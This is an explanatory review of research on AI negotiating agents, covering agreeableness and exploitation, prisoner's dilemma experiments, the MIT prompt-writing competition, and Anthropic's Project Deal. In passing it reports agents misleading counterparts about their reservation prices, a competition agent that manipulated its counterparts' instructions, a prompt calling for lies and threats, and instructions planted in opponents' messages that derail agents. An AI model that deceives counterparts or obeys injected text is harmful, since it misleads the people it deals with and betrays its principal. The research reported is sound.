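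Suppose two agents divide $100, and one of them has another offer worth $34 that it can take if they fail to agree. A deal adds only $66 to that. If they split the $66 evenly, the agent with the other offer gets $34 + $33 = $67. It would expect about the same from an equally firm opponent, so it has not exploited the other agent.

An equal split can hide exploitation when one agent has an outside offer. If two agents are dividing $100 and the one with a $34 outside offer accepts $50 because an even split seems friendlier, it gains only $16 over its alternative, while the other agent gains $50. A less cooperative agent would have insisted on more.

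In the third case, the bicycle's owner is moving abroad tomorrow and tells the agent to take the first offer above $100. The buyer, who would have paid up to $200, offers $133, and the agent accepts. The buyer gets $67 of the $100 surplus, and the agent looks like a pushover in the conversation. But the agent has done what its principal asked, so the quick concession is part of its position.

The value of a quick sale depends on the risk that the buyer will leave. Suppose holding out would raise the price from $133 to $150 if the buyer stayed. With an 80% chance of keeping the buyer, the owner's expected gain from waiting is 0.8 × $50 = $40, which is more than the certain $33 from selling now. With a 60% chance, it is $30, which is less. An agent that accepts $133 from a buyer who clearly won't leave may be conceding more than even an owner in a hurry would want.

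*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test case with the opposite instruction. A software vendor offers 20% off if the agent signs by midnight, but the principal has told the agent not to sign tonight and to insist on a 30-day security review. The agent fails if it signs or even makes a soft commitment. It may have behaved just like the agent that sold the bicycle, so only the principal's instructions determine whether it served the principal well or gave in.

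### Steering an agent towards agreeableness

Two studies measured exposure to exploitation using the prisoner's dilemma instead of haggling. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Because an agent cannot refuse a bad outcome as it can refuse a bad price, the game tests misplaced trust well but bargaining less directly.

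In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) set the trait by shifting the internal activations of Mistral-Nemo, a small open model from 2024. They had it play ten rounds at a time. If both players cooperate in a round, each serves one year in prison, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one cooperates, that player serves five years and the defector goes free.

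The ordinary model's median rate of cooperation against an opponent that always defected was zero, and steering it towards agreeableness raised this to 0.44. Each time the agent cooperates with such an opponent, it serves two more years than if it had defected, and its opponent serves three fewer. Over ten rounds, cooperating at that rate adds about nine years to the 30 the agent would serve if it always defected.

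The steered agent also forgave more and retaliated less. Its median rate of retaliation after a defection fell from 100% to 25% against an opponent that chose at random. In another version, the players announced their moves in advance, and the ordinary model made a different move from the one it had announced in 70% of cases. With high agreeableness, the median rate of such switches fell to zero against an altruistic opponent and to 10% against a selfish one.

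When both players had high agreeableness, they served 60% fewer years between them than an ordinary pair. Full cooperation would save 67% compared with constant defection, so this may be close to the best they could do. But high agreeableness also exposed the individual agent. Ong and colleagues found that agents with high agreeableness or high conscientiousness did worst when judged only by their own years in prison.

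Ong and colleagues did not tell the agent in words to cooperate, so the result is harder to dismiss as obedience to a prompt. It still depends partly on prompts, since they derived the steering directions from contrasting prompts. The main weakness is that they ran these tests on a single small model.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

Sakai and colleagues compared three generations of OpenAI models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 100 games against each of five fixed strategies. In each round, the players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. One of the strategies, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The table shows what an agent would earn from three simple ways of playing, calculated from these rules.

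| Agent's play over ten rounds | Opponent always cooperates | Tit for tat | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Defects only in round ten | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Always defects | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Always defecting scores very well against an opponent that never retaliates, but badly against tit for tat. Always cooperating scores well against both, but earns nothing against an opponent that always defects.

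In one experiment, Sakai and colleagues told each model its scores on the personality questionnaire, including its high score for agreeableness. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o then cooperated more with opponents that always defected or chose at random, and earned less. GPT-5 hardly changed its behaviour towards constant defectors and cooperated only a little more with the random player. Its cooperation with opponents that cooperated or reciprocated rose to nearly 100%.

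Before it received the scores, GPT-5 had often cooperated until the last round and then defected. Against tit for tat, this earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. The personality information therefore lowered GPT-5's score even against friendly opponents, but only by about two points a game.

The researchers then set one trait at a time to its minimum or maximum. Agreeableness had the largest and most consistent effect. Setting it to the maximum raised cooperation with exploitative opponents, but the increase was smaller in each newer model generation. With agreeableness at the minimum, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent.

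Sakai and colleagues conclude that newer models cooperate more selectively, and the results for high agreeableness support this. They also argue that the models were not merely following their prompts, because the models adjusted to their opponents. This argument is less convincing at the minimum setting, where two of the three models defected regardless of the opponent. Those results also do not fit the paper's statement that the models showed no clearly exploitative behaviour, since defecting in every round against a player that always cooperates is about as clear a case of exploitation as the game allows.

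The experiment also used GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. More reasoning might make the model even more selective, or more ready to exploit others, but the main experiments did not test this.

### Issues, outside options and repeated meetings

In theory, a cooperative agent is most vulnerable to exploitation when it bargains over a single issue, has no outside option, will never meet the other side again and believes what the other side says. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

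Noh and Chang's agreeable agent did better in the goods game than when bargaining over money, but later studies found that agreeable agents also lost points when bargaining over several issues. Trading across issues creates a further risk because it usually requires each side to reveal what it wants. As *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) points out, both sides share the gains from disclosure, but the side that discloses bears the risk of exploitation. If an employee admits that flexible hours matter most, for example, the employer may demand more in return for them.

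An outside option can protect an agent only if the agent uses it to refuse bad terms, and agents may not do so. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. The people adapted to the situation, while the models aimed for fixed points regardless of their leverage. An agent like this could accept the friendly $50 proposal in the earlier example without considering its $34 offer.

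The prisoner's dilemma shows most clearly how repeated meetings can favor cooperation. Suppose that the game has a probability *p* of ending after each round, and that the opponent cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. With the point values above, cooperating throughout scores 3/*p* on average. Defecting from the start scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*. Cooperating scores at least as much as defecting when *p* is no more than one half. When *p* is 10%, cooperating averages 30 points and defecting averages 14, but when *p* is 75%, cooperating averages 4 and defecting about 5.3.

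*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) ran tournaments with *p* at 10%, 25% and 75%. The models often mentioned the likely length of the match when explaining their moves. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly in hostile populations. The models were small and are now well out of date, and each tournament was run only once.

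Meeting again helps only if an agent acts on what it has learned. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project involved five issues, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents scored their trust in each of the others and carried only these scores into the next.

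By the fifth negotiation, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments in the main setting. But the scores alone did not significantly increase deals. When Grok-4.1-Fast agents also received instructions on how to use the scores, their deal rate was up to 23 percentage points higher than that of agents without trust scores. The same instructions did not reliably increase deals when the scores were random. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents gave the most accurate scores but benefited less from them.

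The saboteur wanted to prevent a deal rather than win a larger share, so the experiment tests protection from obstruction more than protection from exploitation. Still, it gives reason not to assume that agents will punish bad behaviour once they notice it. Something similar happened in a real shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), where employees goaded an AI shopkeeper in the company's office into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic also reports that customers talked it into many discounts and that it did not reliably learn from its mistakes.

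### Agents that believe what they hear

The most direct test of whether agents lose money by trusting the other side's claims found no simple answer. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint between the two.

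In some conditions only one side knew the other's reservation price. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated from 0 to 4 how honest the informed agent was about its own reservation price and how readily the uninformed agent believed it. Across five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty. By the judge's ratings, they rarely lied outright but often misled the other side or withheld information. In one negotiation, a seller with a reservation price of $1.29 called $1.95 fair. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, which is slightly on the trusting side.

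The trusting, uninformed agents got the larger share of the surplus on all five models. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, uninformed buyers took 70% and uninformed sellers took 68%. Because they did not know the other side's limit, they opened with a price beyond it about two thirds of the time. The informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible. So an agent can believe a misleading message and still do well if its offers are ambitious.

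Both sides ran on the same model, and the claims concerned only the speaker's limit. A buyer can know what rice is worth to it without believing the seller's claims about costs. Claims about quality could do more harm, because the buyer's valuation depends on them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* simulates a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers have to rely on advertising and reputation.

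Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its own gain. This reduced the seller's honesty by up to 0.72 points, although the training never rewarded deception. With one training method, the average price rose above the untrained buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average.

A buyer can always refuse to pay more than its limit, so its bargaining position doesn't explain the loss. A cooperative disposition might, but the buyer may also simply have been confused. Larger models can make the same kind of mistake. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model tried to accept loss-making offers even though it knew its own value or cost.

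Tough offers may be a greater threat than persuasive claims. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open models as personal agents for users. It measured how often they achieved "faithful success", roughly a good result that respects the user's terms. Lowball offers reduced this rate by 7 points relative to a cooperative opponent, and stonewalling reduced it by 9. Claims of urgency or authority had no significant effect overall. Instructions planted in the other side's messages caused the largest drop, 12 points, but that attack targets how the software reads text and has little to do with a friendly temperament.

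### Hard and soft agents in a population

How often exploitation happens, and whether it benefits the exploiter, also depends on who else is negotiating. Suppose there are two types of agent, hard and soft, and each pair negotiates over how to split 100 points. Two soft agents get 50 each. When a hard agent meets a soft one, the hard agent gets 65 and the soft one gets 35. Two hard agents never agree, so both get nothing.

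Let *h* be the share of hard agents in the population, and suppose agents meet at random. A soft agent earns 50 from other soft agents and 35 from hard ones, so its average is 50 − 15*h*. A hard agent earns 65 from soft agents and nothing from other hard ones, so its average is 65(1 − *h*).

| Share of hard agents | A soft agent earns | A hard agent earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.5 | 58.5 | 49.5 |
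| 30% | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 50% | 42.5 | 32.5 | 37.5 |

When hard agents are rare, they earn more than soft ones, so principals have a reason to switch to them. When hard agents are common, they often meet each other and earn less than soft ones. The two types earn the same when 30% of agents are hard. Everyone then averages 45.5 points, so even the hard agents are worse off than agents in an all-soft population, who average 50. The 4.5-point loss comes entirely from meetings between two hard agents, which make up 9% of all meetings and waste 50 points per agent.

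The example depends most on the assumption that two hard agents never agree. If they instead split the money evenly with probability *q* and otherwise get nothing, both types earn the same when the share of hard agents is 0.3/(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.5, this share is 60%, and everyone earns only 41. Once *q* reaches 0.7, hard agents take over the whole population and earn 35 each. Making hard agents somewhat more willing to deal with each other can therefore leave everyone poorer, because more principals find it worthwhile to use them. Average earnings rise again only when *q* is above 0.7.

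Experiments give very different values for *q*. Keluskar and colleagues found that pairs of disagreeable agents reached agreement in at most 1% of negotiations, which is close to the original assumption. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, at least three quarters of the games between two competitive agents ended in a deal or a draw at the midpoint. If most of those draws were deals, a population like this one could become entirely hard.

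The share of hard agents also depends on what agents receive when talks fail. If every agent has an outside option worth 20, a hard agent loses less from a failed negotiation, and the balance moves from 30% hard agents to 50%. An outside option may therefore encourage hard bargaining across the market, even if it protects an agent in a single negotiation. A refusal may also do little harm when an agent can try again. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), statistical agents that made aggressive proposals earned more than either people or language models, although the other players often rejected those proposals.

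The example also assumes that soft agents cannot recognise hard ones or choose whom to deal with. If they could avoid hard agents completely, the hard agents would meet only each other and earn nothing. To replace the invented payoffs with real ones, researchers need to measure how each type of agent does against every other. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues did this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* with language models dividing a set of items, and looked for mixtures of agents that would be in equilibrium.

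### When conceding serves the principal

An agent can be exploited even when its concessions serve its principal well. In the population example, a soft agent that meets a hard one gets 35 points for its principal, while a hard agent in its place would get nothing. The hard agent has still exploited the soft one, since its 65 points depended on the other side's softness. Whether the soft agent was the right one to send is a separate question, which depends on its average payoff against the opponents it is likely to meet.

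Principals want things besides money. A shop owner may accept a lower price to keep a customer, and a landlord may prefer a reliable tenant to the highest rent. An agent's position includes its principal's wishes, so a concession made for these reasons is not excessive.

The objection is particularly strong for experiments with persona prompts. Noh and Chang told all their agents to maximise profit, but also told the agreeable ones to yield under conflict. An agent with both instructions has to break one when its opponent refuses to concede. If its principal wrote the persona deliberately, the agent was following instructions when it yielded. The objection is weaker when the agent yields because of its model's training and the principal never asked it to.

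Some concessions clearly do not serve the principal. In the trust study by Sarker and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5% of negotiations, but in about two thirds of all negotiations an agent accepted terms worse than its no-deal value. With reasoning, that share fell to about 15%. Accepting a deal beyond the principal's limit is a mistake, however much goodwill it creates, unless the principal has changed the limit. Whether a concession within the limit serves the principal depends on what the principal has said about price, speed and goodwill, and many principals will have said nothing.

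## Warmth and dominance as separate traits

Agreeableness may combine two separable traits, friendliness and a readiness to give way. Noh and Chang's agreeable prompt, for example, described an agent that saw others as honest and yielded under conflict. If that agent gets a poor price, the cause may be its yielding rather than its friendliness. The difference matters to a principal because a friendly agent that holds its price might reach agreement more often than a hostile agent and get better prices than one that yields easily.

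### The interpersonal circumplex

Psychologists have separated warmth and dominance since the 1950s with a model called the interpersonal circumplex, which describes how a person deals with others along two axes. Warmth runs from cold to friendly, and dominance runs from submissive to assertive. A person can be high or low on either axis regardless of their position on the other. Vaccaro and Curhan match the axes to the old advice that negotiators should be soft on the people (warmth) and hard on the problem (dominance).

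Suppose a seller wants $110 for a used chair and a buyer offers $70. Here is how a seller from each corner of the map might reply:

| | Submissive | Dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I know money is tight, so $70 is fine. I hope you enjoy it." | "I'd love you to have it, and I see why you'd like to pay less, but I need $110." |
| Cold | "Fine, $70. Just take it away." | "$70 is a joke. Pay $110 or stop wasting my time." |

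Noh and Chang's agreeable prompt describes a warm, submissive agent, and their disagreeable prompt describes an aggressive, guarded agent that is close to cold and dominant. An experiment that uses only these two agents varies warmth and dominance together, so it cannot show which trait affected the price. Separating the effects also requires warm, dominant agents and cold, submissive ones.

### The MIT negotiation competition

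Researchers at MIT collected agents from around the world by running a competition in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026. The researchers modeled the competition on a series of tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

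In the MIT version, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Some were students and others had years of negotiating experience. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A standard opening told the model to "pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation" and to base its behaviour only on the participant's advice. The participants knew that the judges would consider how much an agent gained, how much the two sides gained together, how satisfied the other side was, and how quickly the agent finished.

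The final round had 197 agents and three scenarios: a price negotiation over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The two contracts each had several issues, which left room for logrolling. Every agent met each of the other 196 twice per scenario, once on each side, so there were 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per scenario and 115,836 in total. A preliminary round, in which 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table, added 64,262, bringing the total to 180,098. The figure of about 120,000 in parts of the paper probably refers to the final round alone.

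GPT-4.5 then gave each prompt two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much it emphasised warmth and one for dominance. One of the researchers independently rated a random fifth of the prompts and mostly agreed with the model. Their agreement was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

For each outcome that they could measure on a scale, Vaccaro and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

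outcome = *a* + *b* × warmth + *c* × dominance

Here *b* is the change in the outcome for each extra point of warmth when dominance stays the same, and *c* is the equivalent for dominance. The table multiplies the estimates of *b* and *c* by 100 to show the difference in an agent's own earnings between a score of 0 and a score of 100. An impasse counts as $0 in the price negotiations and as 500 points in the contract negotiations, where one side could earn at most 3,500. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

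| Negotiation | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, closed deals | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, closed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (preliminary) | +$12 | −$12 | (−$2) | (+$1) |
| Chair | +$6 | (−$2) | +$6 | +$8 |
| Employment contract | +223 points | −66 points | (+52 points) | +56 points |
| Rental contract | +452 points | −179 points | (−33 points) | (+20 points) |

Warm agents earned more in all four scenarios when impasses are included, because they closed more deals. When impasses are excluded, they earned less in three of the four. Average deal rates in the final round were between 63% and 69%. By a rough calculation from the regressions, raising an agent's warmth from 0 to 100 increased its deal rate by about 40 percentage points in the table negotiation and by about 15 to 25 in the other three scenarios.

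Dominant agents got better terms in closed deals over the chair and the employment contract. For the chair, the effect was an extra $8, a tenth of the surplus. The seller could sell the chair back to a shop for $40 and the buyer could get a similar one for $120, so the surplus was $80 and each side gained about $40 on average in a closed deal.

Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, about the published study, similarly reports that aggressive agents sometimes secured strong terms when they made a deal but were more likely to reach an impasse.

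### One advantage counted several times

Vaccaro and colleagues report that warm agents also created more value with their counterparts and left them more satisfied. Both findings mostly reflect the fact that warm agents reached deals more often.

In the employment negotiation, closed deals were worth about 4,300 points to the two sides combined, whatever the agents' personalities. A 100-point increase in warmth was associated with 676 more points of combined value across all negotiations, but only 6 more in closed deals, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the rental contract, the gain was 1,043 points across all negotiations and zero in closed deals. So the warm agents were no better at finding trades, which counts against Noh and Chang's explanation of why cooperative agents do well when negotiating several issues.

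After each negotiation, the agents filled in a questionnaire about how satisfied they were with the terms, the process and the other side. In negotiations over the chair, 100 points of warmth raised the counterpart's satisfaction score by about 0.5 when impasses were included, but by only 0.02 in closed deals. Counterparts that reached a deal nearly always reported being satisfied, whether the other agent was warm or cold. Vaccaro and colleagues compared such ratings with those that people gave after 228 negotiations and found a correlation of .58, so the agents' answers are a fair but far from exact guide to human satisfaction.

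Warmth helped an agent's counterpart more than the agent itself. In the rental negotiation, moving an agent's prompt from the bottom to the top of the warmth scale raised its own score by about 455 points and its counterpart's by 650. The counterpart also benefited more in the other three scenarios. In rental negotiations that ended in a deal, the warm agent lost 175 points and its counterpart gained 168, so the points seem to have moved from one side to the other.

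That could be mild exploitation, or it could be that a warm agent closes some negotiations a colder one would lose, which are likely to be difficult ones with poor terms on offer. Suppose warmth raises the deal rate in the rental negotiation from 50% to 75%, which is about what the regressions imply. The extra deals are then a third of all the warm agent's deals. If they alone caused the 179-point drop in the average, they would have to average about 540 points less than the others, or about 2,300 points. An agent should still accept 2,300 points, because an impasse is worth only 500. The warm agent may therefore have conceded nothing extra in the negotiations that a cold agent would also have closed. Comparing results opponent by opponent could settle this, since every agent faced the same opponents, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that comparison.

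### Whether dominance loses deals

Vaccaro and colleagues' detailed regressions give little support to their claim that dominance increases the risk of an impasse. In the three final-round scenarios, an agent's dominance had no significant relation to whether it reached a deal, and the estimate for the chair negotiation was slightly positive. Dominance was associated with fewer deals only in the preliminary table negotiation, and only for one of the two sides.

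More dominant agents had longer conversations, by about four messages from the lowest to the highest dominance score, and longer conversations more often ended in an impasse. This is weak evidence that dominance causes impasses, because a negotiation that is failing for any reason tends to last longer.

If the regressions are right, the harsh agents lost deals because they were cold, and a principal could avoid the impasses by making a firm agent warm. For the chair, estimated average earnings are about $19 for an agent that scores 0 on both traits, $25 for one that scores 100 on one and 0 on the other, and $31 for one that scores 100 on both. In the rental negotiation only warmth mattered, so a warm, dominant agent would do about as well as a warm, submissive one.

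This arithmetic assumes that the effects of the two traits add up. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for an interaction, where the effect of one trait depends on the level of the other, and concluded that there was none. Of 24 such tests on negotiation outcomes, one was significant, which is about what chance would produce. But the tests were not very precise. In the chair negotiation, the data are compatible with an interaction that takes up to $12 from an agent with 100 on both traits, enough to cancel the gain from either one. The finding that warmth and dominance work independently is therefore less secure than the finding that warm agents close more deals.

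### Agents from the four corners

The paper gives an example agent for each combination of high or low warmth and high or low dominance, along with one of that agent's negotiations over the chair. The agent was the seller in all four negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues chose these dialogues as illustrations, so the dialogues can't be used to judge how the agents did on average.

"Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. It opened at $100, thanked the buyer in every message, and came down in steps to $80. That price is exactly halfway between the two sides' alternatives, so the concessions were not a defeat.

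"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt told it to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It asked $150 for a chair, sympathised with the buyer's tight budget and asked about the buyer's plans for the chair. Its first concession was $15 and its last was $2. The buyer knew of a similar chair in a shop for $120, but paid $126 for this one and a bonus cushion. The buyer would have done better to buy the shop's chair unless the cushion was worth at least $6.

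"The Art of the Deal" scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. Its prompt called for lies, threats and personal attacks. As the seller, the agent opened at $150, mocked the buyer's offers, and would not go below $140. It refused the buyer's offer of $120, which would have given it the entire $80 surplus. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from this agent's tactics and that it struggled to claim value as a result. In this dialogue, though, the buyer had good reason to leave regardless of the rudeness, because $140 was more than the shop's price.

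The agent with low scores for both warmth and dominance was called "Loser", and its whole prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible". The low scores mean only that the prompt emphasised neither trait. The agent was not submissive in practice, since it demanded $200 and never changed its demand.

Therapist 2.0 is the best example of the case for combining warmth and dominance. MIT Sloan reports that it was good at reaching deals, claiming value and satisfying its counterparts. According to Católica Lisbon, a Portuguese business school, no agent in the competition left its counterparts more satisfied.

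### The overall winner

NegoMate, the overall winner, stood out more for its preparation than for its personality. Its prompt required it to write a long analysis before bargaining, in which it ranked its objectives, weighed the importance of each issue, set a walk-away price and considered what the other side probably wanted. It then summarised its strategy, including its opening stance, concession plan and bottom line, and kept both the analysis and the summary from its counterpart. The prompt also required it to let the other side name a price first.

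NegoMate earned the most points of any agent in the contract negotiations. It came third in combined value and second in counterpart satisfaction. In a sample negotiation over the chair, it set a minimum price of $100 in its private notes, though it could get only $40 from the shop. It sold the chair for $100, which gave it three quarters of the surplus.

Preparation is a plausible reason for this success, since GPT-4o-mini does not work through a problem before replying unless the prompt asks it to. Setting a $100 limit may also have worked like the ambitious targets of Barry and Friedman's students. But NegoMate is a single agent with a long and careful prompt, and nobody tested it without the preparation.

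The agent that came second in value claimed manipulated its counterparts' instructions, and they rated it among the worst in the competition.

### Whether warmth caused the extra deals

Warm prompts did better in the competition, but warmth may not have been the reason, because participants chose how warm to make their prompts. Those who knew more about negotiation may have written warmer prompts and also included better tactics. The regressions do not control for a prompt's length or its writer's experience.

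The sample prompts make this a serious concern. Therapist 2.0 always had to add at least one offer that did not involve money, such as the cushion, before walking away. That instruction should prevent impasses whatever the agent's tone. The prompt also tells the agent to check whether it wants the price to go up or down before considering any offer. This is useful with a model as weak as GPT-4o-mini, because agents in the competition sometimes argued against their own interests. For example, when Mr. Nice Guy asked for $100, the buyer mentioned the $120 chair and suggested a price closer to $120.

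A prompt that calls for insults and one that never mentions tone could both get a warmth score of 0, because GPT-4.5 gave 0 to prompts that did "not at all" emphasise warmth. Some of the gap between warm and cold agents may therefore come from the difference between careful prompts and careless ones like Loser's.

The dominance score has a similar problem. The instructions to GPT-4.5 listed setting anchors and using one's alternatives as examples of dominance, but a friendly negotiator can use these bargaining tactics too. Takenami and colleagues found that just telling a seller to open high greatly raised its gains, so the $8 that dominance added in the chair negotiation may come more from high opening offers than from an assertive personality.

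By a rough calculation from the published figures, warmth and dominance together account for about a tenth of the variation in agents' average earnings in the bargaining over the chair, and about a quarter in the contract negotiations. The rest comes from other differences between the prompts, along with some luck. One of those differences could easily account for part of what looks like an effect of warmth.

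Vaccaro and colleagues also analysed the agents' language. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive words, and all three were associated with reaching a deal. This fits the idea that a friendly tone keeps the other side talking, but some of the gratitude is part of closing a deal, as when Mr. Nice Guy accepted the $80 with "Thank you for your understanding".

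They compare their result to Axelrod's finding that the most successful strategies were "nice", but the resemblance is fairly loose. In Axelrod's tournaments, a nice strategy never defected first, so the word described a player's moves. Warmth in the competition describes a prompt's content, and Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth while holding out for more than the buyer should have paid.

Experiments that assigned personas give some independent support for an effect of tone. GPT-4o agents closed more deals when Keluskar and colleagues removed the hostile adjectives from the disagreeable prompt, though the new wording differed in more than tone. Vaccaro and Curhan cite two experiments with human participants that match the difference between the results for closed deals and those for all negotiations. One found that communicating warmly was economically counterproductive in bargaining over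 a price. The other found that strategically displaying positive emotion made people more likely to close deals, though it also won them more concessions.

Coldness therefore seems likely to lose agents some deals, but the true effect of warmth may well be smaller than the competition suggests. The participants did not expect warmth to help. Among the 157 who entered both rounds, most of the changes after they saw their first results were towards less warmth and more dominance.

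### Personality engineering

Vaccaro and Curhan propose to solve the problem of self-chosen prompts by assigning warmth and dominance experimentally, which they call personality engineering. A researcher would give agents target levels, such as 50 out of 100 for each trait, and vary each in small steps while keeping everything else the same. The results would map outcomes across the whole circumplex. Separate maps could show an agent's own gains, combined gains and the other side's satisfaction, and the best position would probably differ on each.

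They argue that agents suit this work better than people do. Very few people can be extremely warm and extremely dominant at the same time, even when told to, and people drift from their instructions when they get tired or a counterpart is hostile. An agent can start every negotiation afresh with the same profile, and thousands can negotiate at once. At early 2025 prices and the competition's average message lengths, a thousand chair negotiations on GPT-4o-mini cost less than a dollar.

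The simplest experiment would have four groups of agents, one for each combination of high or low warmth and high or low dominance. Their prompts would contain the same limit, opening price and rules for walking away, and would differ only in the personality description. About 300 independent negotiations per group would usually be enough to detect a rise in the deal rate from 68% to 78%. If the friendly agents still closed more deals, better tactics in their prompts could not explain it.

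Other experiments in the proposal would vary the opponent or the situation. Interpersonal theory predicts that warmth invites warmth and dominance invites submission, so a dominant agent should do well against an agent that gives way and badly against one that does not. Pairing every profile with every other would test this. Researchers could also have an agent start warm and become firmer later, or repeat a negotiation with a more desperate counterpart. Curhan suspects that the balance of power matters, and told Walsh that warmth may count for less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

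Vaccaro and Curhan also want to run the same negotiations with personas based on other models of personality, such as the Big Five. That would show whether agreeableness affects bargaining only through warmth and dominance or also has a separate effect.

The proposal reports no experiment and lists three limits. An agent that writes warmly may not have anything like a warm person's stable disposition. The steps on the scales may not be equal, so raising warmth from 60 to 70 could change behaviour more or less than raising it from 70 to 80. The same persona may also behave differently on another model, so results need repeating across models and prompts.

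Earlier experiments suggest that the second and third limits are serious. Agents responded unevenly to Zakazov and colleagues' steps of agreeableness, and the effect of Ferraz and colleagues' personas varied between models. Researchers also need to check in each setting that agents hold their profile steady, since the personas in Han, Kwon and Gratch's study showed less clearly in a dispute than in small talk. A researcher who assigns a warmth of 70 would have to measure how warm the agent was in the negotiation and check that its dominance had not also changed.

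Random assignment is possible with people too, if an AI system advises them. The Program on Negotiation describes a preregistered online experiment in which pairs of people negotiate by chat, and some receive suggested messages from an AI coach with a warm or a dominant style. Because the coaches are assigned at random, a difference in results could not come from the skill of people who choose to be warm.

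## Whether the findings hold for newer models, real goods and human opponents

Most agents in the persona experiments ran on models from 2024 and 2025, bargained over hypothetical goods, and faced other agents with artificial personas. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the persona. A principal could therefore gain an advantage from the style it tells its agent to adopt, or from the ability of the model that runs the agent.

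### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) allows a comparison of the two in a market with real goods. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped each agent's standing instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack, and nobody could step in once they started.

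Four copies of this market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey. The real market was one of the two all-Opus markets. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

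The random assignment let Anthropic compare the same person, with the same belongings and instructions, under two models. Opus users completed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users, a large difference given that the average participant took part in five or six per market. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20.

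A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from higher opening prices. Opening prices also strongly affected deals in the experiments by Takenami et al. and Cosentino et al. A principal could get that part of the advantage by telling a weaker model what price to ask.

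If the two price effects are additive, they nearly cancel when both sides use Opus, leaving the price only 23 cents higher than if both had used Haiku. On price, a better model therefore mainly moves money from one side to the other. The extra deals could be a real gain, though Opus users may have taken some of them from Haiku users who wanted the same items. A deal is also only worth making if the principal wants the goods, and one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

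The estimates cover completed deals only, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect on price if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

Participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. The fairness averages may also hide a difference between the models, because the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, gains by Opus sellers and Opus buyers would move the average in opposite directions.

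### Instructions to bargain hard

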